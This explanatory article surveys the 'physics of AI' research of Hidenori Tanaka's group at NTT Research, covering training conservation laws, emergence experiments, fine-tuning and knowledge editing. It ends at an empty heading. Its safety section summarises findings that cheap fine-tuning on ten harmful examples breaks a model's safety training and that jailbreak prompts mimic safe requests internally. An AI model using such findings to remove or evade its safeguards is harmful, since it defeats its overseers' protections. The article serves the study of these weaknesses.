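# The "physics of AI" approach of Hidenori Tanaka's group at NTT Research

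## What does Tanaka's group mean by a physics of AI?

The physics of AI is an approach to studying neural networks, the trained computing systems behind current artificial intelligence, the way physicists study nature, with controlled experiments and simple mathematical laws. Several research efforts use the name. The physicist Hidenori Tanaka leads one of them at NTT Research, the Californian basic-research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, and his group works largely at Harvard University. Its members train small networks on artificial tasks whose rules they fully know, look for regularities in how abilities appear and change, and then check whether larger models show the same regularities. They expect such laws to eventually make AI more trustworthy.

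### The group

Tanaka's web page, *Hidenori Tanaka*, lists a physics degree from Kyoto University, a Harvard doctorate in applied physics and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, where one of his advisers was Surya Ganguli, a physicist who studies both brains and artificial neural networks. His early papers concern colloids and the spread of genes through populations. In 2020 he became a group leader at NTT's Physics & Informatics Laboratories, which mainly work on new computing hardware. According to NTT Research's *Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories*, the laboratory first wanted to understand neural networks so that it could build far more energy-efficient systems, and trust and safety became pressing as AI advanced.

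The team moved to Harvard's Center for Brain Science in March 2022, following a 2021 joint research agreement. In April 2024, the company's foundation funded a fellowship program there in the "physics of intelligence". Harvard administers the two-year gift, which can support two postdoctoral researchers and would be worth over $1.7 million if renewed for three more years (NTT Research, 2024). On April 10, 2025, NTT Research (2025) announced that the team would leave its parent laboratory and become a separate Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group, whose mission covers topics from the mechanisms of AI to public trust in it. The core team was then Tanaka, Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana.

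The group's name and membership have since changed. NTT's website now uses the name "PAI Lab", although NTT Research (2026) still used "PAI Group" in April. The lab's page quotes Tanaka with the title "Scientist" and names no director or other members. The World Economic Forum's 2026 biography, *Hidenori Tanaka*, describes him as leader of the group and of the Harvard program. Lubana's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Ekdeep Singh*, now lists his affiliation as Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

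### Some machine learning

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the loss is low and the network can do something it could not do before. "Learning dynamics" means how the parameters and abilities change during training.

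Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, compares the loss to the energy of a physical system with billions of particles, and training to the system's slide to lower energy as it cools. The comparison helps explain why training seldom gets stuck in a valley where the loss is still high. In a billion dimensions, a point from which every direction leads upward is extremely rare unless the loss is already low.

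The group's experiments use two types of network, diffusion models and transformers. A diffusion model makes images. To train one, researchers add random noise to a picture step by step until only noise remains, and teach the network to undo a single step. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, giving it a description of what they want. A transformer, the design behind chatbots, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. It alternates between attention layers, which fetch relevant information from elsewhere in the sequence, and layers that process the information at each position.

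Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's outputs or internal activations, such as whether a generated picture contains a triangle. A successful probe of the internal activations shows that they contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

### The method

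In the slides of a March 2024 talk, *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, Tanaka contrasts ordinary computer programs, which carry out algorithms that people wrote, with language models. Nobody wrote the algorithm a language model uses to solve arithmetic problems; that ability appeared as engineers increased the data, network size and computing power. He describes modern AI systems as "high-dimensional, nonlinear, and stochastic dynamical systems", complex systems of the kind physicists already study, with phenomena to measure first and then explain. The main phenomenon is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as training, data or model size grows.

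Measuring anything cleanly in a large commercial model is hard, because nobody knows exactly what its training data contained. So the group builds a model system, a small and fully controllable setup that stands in for the larger model as fruit flies do for other animals in biology. Lubana also uses the phrase "model system" in a lecture that Goodfire published, and he takes his inspiration from neuroscience. The researchers pick one phenomenon and write a synthetic task that should produce it, using data generated by their own rules. They vary the data and record what changes. If the results follow a pattern, they propose a simple law for it, then look for the same pattern in a bigger model or in natural data.

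In one example from the slides, each prompt names five functions to apply in turn to a short string of characters. Each position has five options, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The researchers trained a transformer on between 50 and 100 of these chains, and it could then handle all 3,125. Probes suggested that attention selects the function to apply and the next layer applies it. No one could run this test on a chatbot, because no one could say which chains of operations its training text had left out. The group's best-known synthetic task, in which a diffusion model must draw combinations of shape, size and color missing from its training images, also depends on controlling what the training data contains.

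### Steam engines and brains

Tanaka defends the enterprise by pointing out that the steam engine came before the physics that explains it. The first commercially successful steam engine dates from 1712 and Watt's engine from 1776, but Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics only in 1824. In his slides, Tanaka pairs electrical engineering with solid-state physics, and chemical engineering with the physics of soft matter, in the same way, and suggests that ChatGPT may be another case of a technology arriving before its physics.

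The dates are evidence against the complaint that a theory developed after the machine has nothing left to contribute. They are much weaker evidence that neural networks obey laws as compact as Carnot's. His limit on an engine's efficiency depends only on two temperatures, and it is still unknown which quantities, if any, could play that role for a network with billions of weights. The slide's historical examples are also all successes, because a technology that never acquired a neat theory would not be included.

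Tanaka's second and bolder argument is that "universal mechanisms of intelligence" arise from shared tasks and shared data. On this view, brains and artificial networks should arrive at similar solutions because they face similar problems in the same physical world. If he is right, an experiment on an artificial network is also an experiment on intelligence in general, and it is far easier than recording from a living brain.

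This claim is too strong as stated. In the function experiment just described, an LSTM, an older type of network, failed to generalize on the same task where the transformer succeeded, so the design of the network also matters. People and machines also learn from different amounts of data. Ganguli, who shares the ambition of a joint science, estimates that a large language model is trained on around ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million. A milder claim, that the structure of a task favors some mechanisms over others, is consistent with both points. Most of the group's results on artificial networks do not depend on even this claim, because they concern only those networks.

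### Conservation laws in training

The group's first papers on learning dynamics took the word "physics" more literally, and one short derivation gives the flavor of them. Many networks contain batch normalization, a component that rescales the signals passing through a layer so that their spread stays fixed. Doubling all the weights just before it therefore makes no difference to the output. Let q be the list of those weights and f(q) the loss. Then f(sq) = f(q) for every positive number s. The loss is flat along the line from the origin through q, so the gradient has no component along that line:

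q · ∇f(q) = 0

Now imagine training as a continuous motion against the gradient, dq/dt = −∇f(q). The squared length of q changes at the rate

d|q|²/dt = 2q · dq/dt = −2q · ∇f(q) = 0

so |q|² never changes. It is a conserved quantity, like the angular momentum of a planet, and the weights can only move around on the surface of a sphere. Real training, however, proceeds in finite steps of size η, from q to q − η∇f(q). Multiplying out the new squared length gives

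|q − η∇f|² = |q|² + η²|∇f|²

because the middle term vanishes. Each step leaves the sphere along a tangent and lands slightly outside it. If |q| = 1, the gradient has length 2 and η = 0.1, the new |q|² is 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.04.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, a paper that appeared at a major conference in 2021 with Tanaka as senior author, turned this observation into a general scheme. They found conserved quantities for two further symmetries common in neural networks, and worked out how ordinary training practice breaks all three laws. Weight decay, a routine that shrinks the weights a little at every step, pulls q inward while the finite steps push it outward. With decay strength λ,

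d|q|²/dt = η|∇f|² − 2λ|q|²

When the two effects balance, the weights rotate at a constant angular speed of √(2λ/η) regardless of the data, although noise from random batches of examples complicates this.

The researchers tested the equations on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with millions of weights, which they trained on a standard collection of photographs called Tiny ImageNet. The equations matched the measurements almost perfectly, and in one version of the network they covered 12,751 separate combinations of weights. That is impressive because nobody had simplified the network to suit the theory. But the formula for |q|² is not a full forecast, because it contains the gradients, which Kunin and colleagues had to take from the training run itself. Only the law for the simplest symmetry, which concerns the sum of certain weights in the last layer, predicts the whole curve before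 training begins.

Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, then asked what the broken law is useful for. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a physical system's action, the quantity from which physicists derive its motion, has a corresponding conserved quantity. Tanaka and Kunin described training in the same terms, with the loss as potential energy and the learning rule as kinetic energy. Both energies usually share the symmetry in textbook mechanics, but here the kinetic energy lacks it, because multiplying q by s leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the squared speed by s². The quantity that Noether's theorem would otherwise conserve therefore drifts, and their equation describes how.

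The drift is useful. Only the direction of q affects the loss, and it changes as if the gradient were divided by |q|². A run of steep gradients increases |q|², which makes later steps smaller. Engineers had already designed an algorithm, RMSProp, to do this, and the two formulas have the same form. To test whether the effect matters, Tanaka and Kunin trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, with and without resetting the length of each set of weights after every step. At a learning rate of about 0.001, the reset made almost no difference. At about 0.03, the networks without the reset were more accurate, as the theory predicts, because the drift exists only when steps are large. This is good evidence that the drift helps, but it does not establish that the similarity to RMSProp explains everything batch normalization does.

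A related conservation law proved useful for pruning, which is the removal of unneeded weights from a network. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) used the law to explain why earlier pruning methods sometimes deleted an entire layer, which ruined the network. Their algorithm avoids this and needs no training data. It remained competitive with the best methods of its kind while removing up to 99.99 percent of the weights.

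Researchers have continued to study these laws. Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, cite *Neural Mechanics* alongside several later papers on conservation laws in training.

### From parameters to abilities

From 2023 the group increasingly studied what networks can do, such as whether they can add two numbers or draw a blue triangle. Knowing the length of a weight vector is not enough to tell whether a network has such abilities. All four 2024 papers on Tanaka's publication list deal with what networks can do, including how they chain functions, reason in steps, respond to fine-tuning, and adapt to examples in a prompt.

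Tanaka presents the two bodies of work as one program, in which some structure in the task (a symmetry in the first case, the way concepts combine in the second) shapes learning. The conservation laws can be proved from the design of the network and hold for any data, so the researchers could test them directly on a working image network. But a law about abilities begins as a pattern in a synthetic task that the researchers wrote themselves. It may be far more interesting to someone who wants to know what an AI system will do, but experiments have to show whether it holds beyond that task.

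Other work under similar names differs mainly in scope and approach. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's "Physics of Language Models" also relies on synthetic data but studies only language models. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, recommends open-ended exploration of toy models over building them to confirm a particular result. Ganguli's proposal is by far the broadest, covering quantum hardware and digital copies of brains as well as the theory of learning.

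## How do small experiments explain the sudden appearance of abilities?

The group's explanation of emergence starts from an experiment with colored shapes. The group proposed that a complex ability requires several simpler ones at once, so a model lacks it until it has learned the last of them. Later experiments complicated that idea, and one led the group to a different explanation, based on a threshold borrowed from physics.

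### Drawing a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested whether a diffusion model can draw combinations it has never seen. Each picture in their synthetic task showed one object defined by three concepts: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images covered only four of the eight possible combinations: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one concept. The network received three numbers, one per concept, instead of a written prompt, so failures could not be due to misread language.

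The researchers arranged the eight combinations as the corners of a cube and joined those that differ in one value, forming what they call a concept graph. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of values in which they differ. Of the four missing combinations, three are at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2. Producing any of the four would count as compositional generalization.

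To score the pictures, the researchers trained three probes, one for each concept, and multiplied their outputs. If the probes give a picture 0.9 for shape, 0.9 for size and 0.2 for color, its accuracy is about 0.16. (The paper's appendix instead counts the share of 50 generated pictures that all three probes judge correct, which is nearly the same thing.)

The network learned the combinations in order of distance. By the fourth epoch, or pass through the training images, it had roughly mastered shape and size. It kept drawing almost everything in red until about epoch 10, because three of the four training combinations are red. It began to use blue correctly around epoch 20 for the missing combinations at distance 1, and around epoch 40 for the small blue triangle. When the researchers added a fourth concept, background color, the network again learned the combinations at distance 1 first,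 then 2, then 3.

Rare concepts slowed this down. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles in the training data from 0 to 300, and about ten were enough for the network to start changing colors. Changing shapes was harder and began only once the number of large red triangles passed a clear threshold. In both cases the network needed more examples to produce the missing combinations than the training combinations, so a network can handle a rare concept in familiar pictures and still fail with it in new ones.

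The distance rule had mixed results on 15,000 photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, with gender, smiling and hair color as the concepts. The model generally learned combinations at distance 1 before those at distance 2, but it learned one combination missing from the training data before even the combinations it was trained on. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs. That is plausible, but it means that frequency can override distance, and the concept graph contains no information about frequency. The researchers call distance only a "null model", because it treats every concept as equally hard.

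### A law for combined skills

Okawa and colleagues also proposed a simple law, which Tanaka presented in his 2024 talk. Suppose an ability requires n skills, and at each training step the network has a chance p of learning any skill it still lacks. The skills are independent and the network never forgets one. After t steps the chance that it still lacks a given skill is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has all n is

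P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

Solving for t gives the step at which P reaches a chosen level P*:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Skills needed | Step at 10% | Step at 50% | Step at 90% | Length of the rise from 10% to 90% | 90% step divided by 10% step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | about 220 steps | 22 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | about 300 steps | 2.9 |

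Composition does delay an ability, but the delay grows slowly. Once n is large, doubling the number of skills adds only about 70 steps. The claim about suddenness is weaker. According to Tanaka's slides, the learning curve becomes sharper as the task becomes more compositional. This is true only relative to the time already elapsed, which is why the curve for ten skills looks far steeper on a logarithmic axis, the usual way to plot an ability against computing power. Counted in steps, the rise takes longer, and even at its steepest the curve for ten skills climbs by only 0.4 percentage points per step, against 1 point at the start of the curve for a single skill.

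The researchers wrote down this law after seeing their curves and compared the two by eye, without estimating p. Taken literally, the law also conflicts with the experiment. By about epoch 20 the network could draw large blue triangles and small blue circles, so it seemed to have every skill needed to draw a small blue triangle, but it took another twenty epochs to do so. In his slides, Tanaka avoids this problem by letting n stand for concept distance. The halfway points for distances 1 and 2 should then differ by a factor of 1.8, whatever the value of p, which roughly fits epochs 20 and 40. But n then no longer counts skills, and two approximate dates are not enough to show that this formula is the right one.

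### Is the suddenness only in the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities appear suddenly because of the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five digits and a network gets each digit right with probability q. The whole answer is right with probability q⁵. If q improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 59 percent, and most of the increase comes late.

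The researchers tested the argument on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

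Schaeffer and colleagues were criticizing research on large language models in general, not Tanaka's group, but a product of three probe outputs has the same form as q⁵ and is open to the same objection. When Okawa and colleagues combined the three outputs additively instead of multiplying them, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues as making similar claims, though the two papers agree on the arithmetic and interpret it differently.

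The best reply is that some tasks are all or nothing. A small red triangle is no use to someone who asked for a small blue one, even though it gets two of the three concepts right. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) add in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that a smooth metric may be smooth because it ignores the point of the task. For the sum 10 + 11, a metric that counts wrong digits gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

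This justifies the product as a measure of success, but it does not show that anything sudden happened inside the network. Showing that would require a jump in a continuous quantity such as the loss. Such jumps seem to exist. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, continuous metrics smooth out some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that large models might still have genuinely emergent abilities.

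### Knowing the parts is not enough

The multiplicative law assumes that a network with all the necessary skills can also combine them. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, found that this is not always true. In their experiment, a transformer applied chains of five functions to a string of six characters. Most of the functions replaced each character with another according to a fixed table. A transformer trained only on the 21 single functions could not chain them. Adding ten chains to the training data was enough for it to generalize to new chains, as long as the functions kept their usual positions. If any function may appear in any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 chains, and no mixture of training data that the researchers tried enabled the transformer to apply them all.

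The transformer also had to write down the result of each function before applying the next. When it had to give the final answer directly, it failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the fixed order in which information passes through a transformer's layers. To apply F and then G in one pass, G must be in a later layer than F; to apply G and then F, the network needs another copy of one of them. Writing out the intermediate result lets it use the same layers again. The transformer could answer directly for pairs in which one function changed the characters and the other only rearranged them, and training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough.

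The order of learning depended on the training data. When the data contained single functions and a few chains, the network mastered short chains before long ones. With 25 random chains, it did better on long chains first, and with 50 that trend disappeared. Tanaka's slides describe a "wave of generalization" across the concept graph and call the dynamics "universal", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

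The distance rule might still hold. One option in five at each position does nothing, so a random chain contains four active functions on average, which makes the training chains closer to long chains than to short ones. This is a conjecture made after the fact, and the researchers sorted these learning curves by length, not by distance from the training chains.

They worked out on paper how a one-layer transformer could divide the task between attention and the next layer, then found the predicted division in trained networks. They had no formula for when the ability would appear.

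### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

If a network fails to draw what the prompt describes, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may not bring the ability out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) set out to distinguish these cases. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for small blue ones. At first the networks drew something close to one of the training combinations. Later, their output shifted abruptly toward small blue circles.

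Networks learned a concept faster when it had a stronger concept signal, the researchers' term for how much an image changes when the concept changes. They learned color sooner when the red and blue contrasted more, and size sooner when the difference in size was bigger.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Lubana hypothesized that the abrupt turn marks the moment when the network acquires the ability, and colleagues tested this on copies of the network from different points in training. They used two alternatives to ordinary prompting: strengthening the component for "blue" inside the network, and asking in the prompt for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in all five training runs from about step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Neither method worked before the turn, so the interventions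 themselves probably did not supply the missing ability.

Another test suggests that the delay comes from the component that processes the prompt. When the researchers took this component from a fully trained network and put it into earlier copies, ordinary prompts began to work at roughly the same point as the two special methods. The network had apparently learned to draw small blue circles before it learned to connect the request with that ability. The gap was much larger on CelebA faces. Ordinary prompts for a woman with a hat, a combination missing from the training data, failed throughout 2 million steps, while internal intervention began to succeed at around 500,000.

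This may explain the twenty epochs in the original experiment, where the researchers used only ordinary prompts. The network may have been able to draw small blue triangles well before it did so on request.

Lubana's hypothesis was a prediction, and it held up when tested. The paper's equations for the path of learning describe the curves but don't predict them, because the researchers had to supply the times at which the network learns each concept. Neither the loss nor the ordinary accuracy curve shows when the ability appears. The evidence for a sudden change in this experiment comes from the interventions, which start to work at nearly the same step in every run.

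### Extensions and outside tests

The group has since looked for a version of the problem that is easier to analyze mathematically. NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Present Breakthrough Research on AI Deep Learning at ICLR 2025* (2025) describes a follow-up without images, in which the network learns to reproduce points from a structured set of clusters.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) make the most direct outside challenge in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, which names the group's studies among those that mainly test single objects. They built scenes with up to ten objects and trained diffusion models to control color, number and position. Each test paired two concepts with ten values each, such as ten colors and ten counts, and left between 0 and 80 of the 100 combinations out of training. The more combinations they left out, the worse the networks did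 on the missing ones. Matching colors to objects was the easiest to generalize, counting was harder and spatial relations were the hardest. These results do not contradict the concept-graph study, which left out half of a very small set, but they suggest that its networks scored perfectly because the scenes were easy.

Other researchers have studied questions that the multiplicative law leaves open. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proposes that composition is possible because a network that removes noise from each part of a picture using mostly nearby pixels can assemble parts it has never seen together. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) points out that Okawa and colleagues' data had no hierarchy of small parts forming larger ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation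 in their own work.

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got trained diffusion models to generate combinations of digits and colors, and of facial features, that were absent from the training data. This resembles the hidden capabilities result, but their method starts from an example picture of the missing combination, so it is weaker evidence that the network already had the ability.

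### A threshold from physics

Percolation theory describes, for example, how water gets through porous rock. As more channels open at random between the pores, small connected pockets form. At a critical density of channels, these pockets merge into one network that spans the rock. Lubana and colleagues used this theory to explain how a transformer learns which words belong together.

The researchers invented a language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "lawyer", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided equally into ten classes. Every pairing within a class is valid, but the training sentences use only 15 percent of these pairs. A network trained on sentences about tall men, stoic men and tall lawyers might infer that lawyers can be stoic. This inference follows a path of links, where each observed pair links an entity to a property. When there are few links, they connect only small,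 separate groups. Once the number of links passes a threshold, most of the class is connected, and the network can in principle infer the remaining pairs.

For E entities and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) links. Each class here has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 links should be enough, or 0.25 percent of the 162,000 possible pairs. The network apparently passed this threshold long before its behavior changed, since the researchers estimate that by the time of the change, memorized pairs alone could account for a score of about 15 percent. The theory therefore predicts how the time before the transition scales, but not how long it is. That time should grow in proportion to √K, so four times as many properties should double it.

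The network learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, going from almost no correct sentences to perfect accuracy. The loss dropped sharply at the same point, and scores on other tasks, such as unscrambling sentences, jumped soon afterward. The drop in loss is the group's strongest evidence against the metric objection, because the loss is continuous and nobody chose it for being harsh. The result also fits the stricter definition of emergence that Lubana and colleagues propose, which requires several tasks to improve together as the network learns a structure they share. However, Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas this jump occurred during the training of one network.

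Percolation is meant to explain a later and gentler change, not the most dramatic jump in the experiment. After roughly 10,000 steps, the network began to pair entities with descriptive properties it had never seen them with. Its score rose gradually to 30–35 percent, with a small drop in the loss. Memorization could have reached 20 percent at best, so the network was generalizing.

When the researchers varied the number of properties, K, and divided the training time by √K, the transition points lined up. They had already seen the delay in these experiments, so this was not a forecast. But the square root came from the theory and was not adjusted to fit the data, which makes this the best quantitative result in the group's work on emergence. For unscrambling sentences, the delay grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties made the delay eight times as long. With 1,800 entities, the exponent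 rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues estimated both exponents from the data and have no explanation for them.

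## How is this work meant to make AI safer?

Tanaka's group hopes to learn how abilities and habits form during training, so that developers can shape them there instead of patching the finished model. The argument is spread over many papers and announcements. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Researchers write the training data themselves, so they know its structure exactly.
2. They find a law that connects this structure with what a network learns and when.
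3. The law predicts what a larger model will learn, or what it can already do without showing it.
4. Developers use the prediction to choose training data or to design better tests.
5. The resulting system deserves more trust.

The group explains in its papers why it uses synthetic data, and it promises on its web page, NTT Research's *PAI Lab*, that the laws of AI "will direct its development" and lead to AI that is effective and trustworthy. It connects its experiments to that goal only in individual papers, as advice on a particular technique such as filtering data. For the general argument, a reader has to assume that a law found in a small network will correctly predict what a commercial model does, and that the developer would act on the prediction.

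### Ethics from within

In April 2025, NTT Research gave the group a three-part mission. The first part is to study the mechanisms of AI, so as to "integrate ethics from within, rather than through a patchwork of fine-tuning". The second is to work as experimental physicists would, building AI systems that the group can fully control and observing step by step how they learn. The third is to repair trust between AI and the people who operate it, through "improved operations and data control", which NTT does not explain further.

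The phrase about ethics is the most substantive because it implies something testable. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. If the group is right, fine-tuning does not change the model deeply enough.

Tanaka made a broader argument at NTT's 2025 conference, according to the technology site Ubergizmo. He said that AI will inevitably surpass human intelligence in many respects, and that people should seek harmony with it by understanding it deeply. He contrasted dystopian Western stories about AI with a more optimistic Japanese view, in which AI can become a cooperative part of society. He also warned that AI could deepen polarization if left unchecked.

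This is a hope about how people and AI might live together, and the group's experiments have little bearing on it. The group's most useful results for safety are mostly reasons to worry about current methods, although the lab's page quotes Marie Curie on understanding more so that we may fear less.

### Does fine-tuning change what a model can do?

The group's evidence against fine-tuning begins with image classifiers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of objects, and the box's position indicated which kind was shown. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box. The researchers then tried a common remedy for such shortcuts, fine-tuning the networks on 2,500 pictures without boxes.

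In one test, 60 percent of the original training pictures contained the box. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified 75.7 percent of pictures without the box correctly, so it seemed to have stopped relying on the box. But when the researchers put boxes back in random positions, its accuracy fell to 23.6 percent. When they left the box in place and swapped the picture behind it, the network still gave the answer that matched the box 83.4 percent of the time.

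Lubana and colleagues explain this through the shape of the loss. Two networks that solve the same task lie in the same valley if blending their weights, in any proportion, also gives a network with low loss. They conjecture that networks with a barrier of high loss between them rely on different features. Fine-tuning with small steps usually keeps a network in the valley where it started. "Changing the mechanism requires you to go over the mountain," Tanaka said in the announcement by NTT Research (2023).

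Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, which drives the network out of its valley. The other rewards similar internal activations for pictures with and without the box. In the same test, the repaired network scored about 74 percent on clean pictures and 73 percent with boxes in random positions. When the researchers swapped the pictures, its answer matched the box only 9 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

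That is a large improvement, but the method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and to have examples with and without it. A harder test used a hundred kinds of objects and put boxes in 90 percent of the training pictures, and the repaired network still followed the box 46 percent of the time. Tanaka suggested that the method could stop a system that sets credit limits from relying on gender, but the experiments covered only image classifiers with artificial shortcuts.

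*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies the question in small transformers. Tanaka and Lubana wrote the paper with researchers at Cambridge, University College London and Michigan. In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most unbalanced version, 99.9 percent of its training was on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could take the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one.

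The fine-tuned network apparently took it, counting the a's and adding 1. For a string with three a's and four b's it gives the right answer, 4, but it also answers 4 when there are three a's and seven b's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a thin layer over the ability to count a's, which is still there.

To check, the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from the network, and it went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. A probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. They also fine-tuned the network to count a's again, which it relearned in about 3,000 steps. A network that had started out counting b's took somewhat longer, 4,500 steps, and needed a higher learning rate. When the original training had included more b's, relearning took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

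Fine-tuning is not always this shallow. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate, and at a tenth, some of the old ability faded. The pretraining data also mattered. If 30 percent of pretraining was on b, the network learned to count b's properly without using the shortcut, as long as the shortcut sometimes failed during fine-tuning. This is the paper's best support for working on pretraining, because the pretraining data determined what fine-tuning could build on.

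A more realistic test used language models trained on simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In the fairest comparison, fine-tuning had cut twists to 12 percent of one model's stories, and a control model that had never seen a twist also started at 12 percent. The fine-tuned model regained its suppressed ability faster than the control learned it, reaching 56 percent after 30 steps of training on twists and 69 percent after 300, compared with 31 and 44 percent for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with twists in 81 percent of its stories compared with 75 percent for the fine-tuned model.

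These percentages are rough. Nearly all the figures for this experiment are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. The loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

Jain and colleagues warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which they cite, supports the warning with evidence from deployed models. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless data weakened its safety training. The damage was greater when they used ten harmful examples, which broke the safety training in a fine-tuning run that cost less than 20 cents.

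That result is consistent with the wrapper explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study measured only behavior. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examines the network's internal activations, again using an artificial grammar. It found that safety fine-tuning separates the activations for safe and unsafe requests into clusters. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, produce activations closer to those of safe requests.

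Jain and colleagues studied brief training on fixed examples. Their result may not carry over to the long runs of reinforcement learning that developers now also use, in which a model tries out responses and receives a score for them.

In their experiment with colored shapes, Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on pictures in which the only small objects were triangles. The model drew small triangles when they asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on large blue triangles did not correct this, even at the full learning rate. Fine-tuning on small circles made the model forget colors and shapes it had already mastered.

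Okawa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is "generally insufficient" for learning new abilities, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one deliberately difficult setup. The forgetting is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only adds a thin wrapper. Perhaps the old abilities survived but prompts no longer elicited them, though the researchers did not test this. The much higher learning rate may alone explain the difference.

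### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise than fine-tuning. An algorithm changes a few of a model's weights to alter one fact and leave everything else alone. In practice, edits often do wider damage. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*.

They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different circular orders. A small transformer learned facts such as which entity comes two places after another, and recalled them with 94 to 99 percent accuracy. Its activations for the entities formed a ring, much as large language models' activations for the months of the year do.

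The researchers then edited single facts with a standard algorithm called ROME. Accuracy on facts outside the edited order fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one place away from the old one on the circle, 67 points when it was two places away, and 76 when it was three. Even correcting one of the network's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. The more an edit distorted the ring, the more accuracy the network lost. Among the corrections, distortion statistically accounted for 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

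Nishi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The model's internal representations of the months lost their ring shape, and its score on a general reasoning test gradually fell as the edits moved the answers further from the original ones. The researchers made 36 edits in each run because damage to large models is easiest to detect after many edits.

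They regard this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the broken ring causes the damage. A more distant edit also contradicts more of what the network has learned and may require a larger change to the weights, which could cause both the broken ring and the lost accuracy.

Their practical advice does not depend on settling the question. They recommend trying an editing method on a small artificial task first, and not trusting it at scale if it fails there. This is the group's most usable proposal for testing, and it does not require finding a law. The test can only rule methods out, since a method that passes could still fail on a large model.

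### Building safety in from the start

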